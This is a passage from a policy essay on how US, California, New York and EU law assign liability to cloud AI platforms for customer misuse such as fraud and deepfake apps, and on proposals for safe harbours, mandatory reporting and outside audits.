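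Meta's reported threshold of 95% can be read the same way. It would suit a company that expected to lose 19 times as much by banning an honest advertiser as by keeping a fraudulent one.

### Child abuse material and the duty to report

US law is clearest on child sexual abuse material. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, an online service must report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. In 2024, Congress extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. It also required providers to preserve what they report for a year, up from 90 days.

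A large provider that knowingly fails to report child sexual abuse material faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. But the U.S. Code does not require providers to monitor their customers or search for the material. Heim and colleagues overstate the American duty when they describe laws of this kind as obliging cloud companies to "detect and report" it. AWS checks images on Bedrock by choice, and if it stopped, it would have less to report but would not break this law.

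### Disputed immunity for AI output

For most other harms, the main question in American law is whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act applies. This 1996 law generally prevents people from suing an online service over content someone else provided. It protects Facebook when a user posts a lie, but a model generates new text, so a court has to decide who provided it.

*Bouck v. Meta* concerned advertisements for worthless shares. In March, the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because Meta's AI tool had allegedly written some of the false statements (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). On the same day, the same judge dismissed a similar case in which Meta had allegedly only promoted the scammers' own ads. Meta won *Bouck* in June on securities law grounds.

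Two other points in the March ruling matter to cloud platforms. The judge rejected Meta's argument that it did not know about the fraud because software had reviewed the ads. If other courts agree, a platform may be unable to claim that it did not know about a flag because no person read it. The judge also found that Meta's rules against scams were not a promise to its users to enforce them. A scam victim would probably have trouble arguing that a cloud platform's acceptable use policy is such a promise.

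Other courts have allowed claims over AI output to continue, at least in the early stages, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that a federal court found it plausible that the defendants in a case over a teenager's conversations with a chatbot owed users a duty of care. Fortune (2025) quotes an observer of the case who thought it significant that the chatbot's maker, Character.AI, had not relied on Section 230. Developers have won cases too. OpenAI defeated a defamation claim in Georgia, and in a suit over a university shooting it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

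These cases mostly concern companies that offered their own AI products to the public. A cloud platform that runs another developer's model could argue that the output came from the developer's model and the customer's prompt. That argument seems weaker when Google sells Gemini, which Google developed.

Even a platform with a good defence may now have to pay for a long lawsuit. In August, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that a company cannot appeal immediately when a judge denies it Section 230 protection. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticised the decision. A defence is worth much less if a company can establish it only on appeal after a trial than if it ends the case in the first months.

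### California, New York and Europe

California has gone further on fake nude images. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companies that provide services to a "deepfake pornography service", meaning a service whose primary purpose is making such images. A legislative analysis lists hosting companies and payment processors among the law's targets.

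Suppose the student uploads a classmate's photograph to such an app, which runs on Azure. The classmate can send Microsoft evidence of what the app does. If Microsoft does not stop serving the app within 30 days, the law presumes that it knowingly or recklessly helped. The classmate could then claim up to $50,000 without proving the exact loss, or up to $250,000 if there was malice. The law would not apply in this way to a general image model that somebody misused. It also exempts conduct that Section 230 protects, so the parties could again argue over whose content AI output is.

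Other state laws target developers. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have duties under these laws for models they train, but selling access to someone else's model does not make them its developer.

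European law separates hosting from development in a similar way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores customers' content is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. Governments may not require it to monitor everything. The company must give reasons when it suspends a customer for illegal content or a breach of its terms, and must tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A cloud company is clearly a host when it stores the scammer's website, but it is less clearly just storing a customer's content when its model writes the scam.

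A German case suggests that a company may be legally responsible for what its AI writes. A Techdirt article describes a Munich court's temporary order against Google, whose AI search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. However, a customer's private use of a model is a different situation, and other courts may not follow a regional court's decision.

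The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on their developers. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, including those from misuse, and report serious incidents.

| Law | Platform | Developer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US child abuse reporting | Must report what it knows about | Same, if it runs the service | Same, if it is itself an online service provider |
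| Section 230 | Possible protection, untested for hosted models | Doubtful protection for its model's output | Protection for what its users post |
| California's AB 621 | Presumed to be helping if it does not act within 30 days | Same, if it supplies the app | Directly liable if it runs the app |
| California's SB 53 | Only for the largest models it develops | Safety plans and incident reports | No duty |
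| EU Digital Services Act | Duties as a host | Only if it is also a host | Only if it hosts users' content |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Only for models it develops | Risk and incident duties | Other parts of the Act may apply |

The bank scammer is defrauding customers. Fraud is illegal almost everywhere, but none of the laws in the table clearly requires a platform to look for it.

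### Liability and safe harbours

Making platforms pay for the harm their customers cause would directly address the undercounting. In the example, a platform that had to pay the full $1 million would suspend at a probability of one third instead of two thirds. But it would also have more reason to drop honest customers who look risky, especially small ones. For the customer who pays $5,000, the threshold would fall from 2% to 0.5%. Security researchers and small start-ups could lose access over a few false alarms.

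Limiting liability to cases where the platform ignored good evidence would reduce that danger, and AB 621 works roughly this way. Lawmakers could also make platforms compensate customers they suspend carelessly, so that mistakes in both directions cost them money. But a thirty-day deadline is too long for fraud, because a model can write 200 texts in a few minutes. A shorter deadline would be reasonable when the evidence comes from a bank or the police.

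Liability that depends on knowledge also gives a platform an incentive not to look for misuse, because ignorance can reduce its legal risk. A safe harbour would remove that incentive by protecting a platform from liability for misuse it missed, provided it verified risky customers, reviewed serious flags and answered complaints promptly. The Digital Services Act already has a modest version, under which a host does not lose its protection merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith.

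Platforms might do only what is on the list. They would also have the most expertise to offer when officials wrote it, and could steer it towards things they already do. Lawmakers could instead base the protection on results. A platform would keep it only if it caught a reasonable share of test accounts and suspended few honest ones, and the required results could become stricter as detection improved. This would be harder to administer than a checklist, but a checklist written for 2024 would have included little about thieves using stolen keys to run up a million dollars in charges overnight.

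### Mandatory reporting and outside audits

Governments could require platforms to report serious misuse to the authorities, publish enforcement totals, or do both. Publishing totals would be easier, since the useful ones reveal no customer's prompts. Reports on individual customers are harder to justify because a platform that feared a fine might report every flag. At the 0.9% precision in the earlier example, more than 99 of every 100 reports would then concern an innocent request.

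Requiring companies to search their customers' messages would also raise a constitutional problem in the United States. A court might treat the company as an agent of the government, and evidence from a search without a warrant could become unusable. This is one reason to keep the approach of the child abuse law, which requires companies to report what they know but not to search. Limiting the reporting duty to serious cases that a person has confirmed would also keep most false alarms away from the police.

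A platform that hardly looked for misuse could still easily meet a reporting duty of this kind, since it would have nothing to report. Heim and colleagues make the related point that AI developers' own reports may be unreliable, because developers have growing incentives to obscure the results.

Outside audits could check whether a platform was looking for misuse. Customers might reasonably object to an accounting firm seeing confidential prompts that they had agreed to show only to AWS. But auditors can learn a lot without opening real customers' prompts, by running their own test accounts and reviewing the platform's staffing and handling of complaints. Auditors would have reason to be lenient if the platform chose and paid them, but a regulator could assign them and collect their fees from all the platforms. Auditors could also send identical test requests to Claude and Nova on Bedrock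 to see whether AWS treated the two accounts alike.
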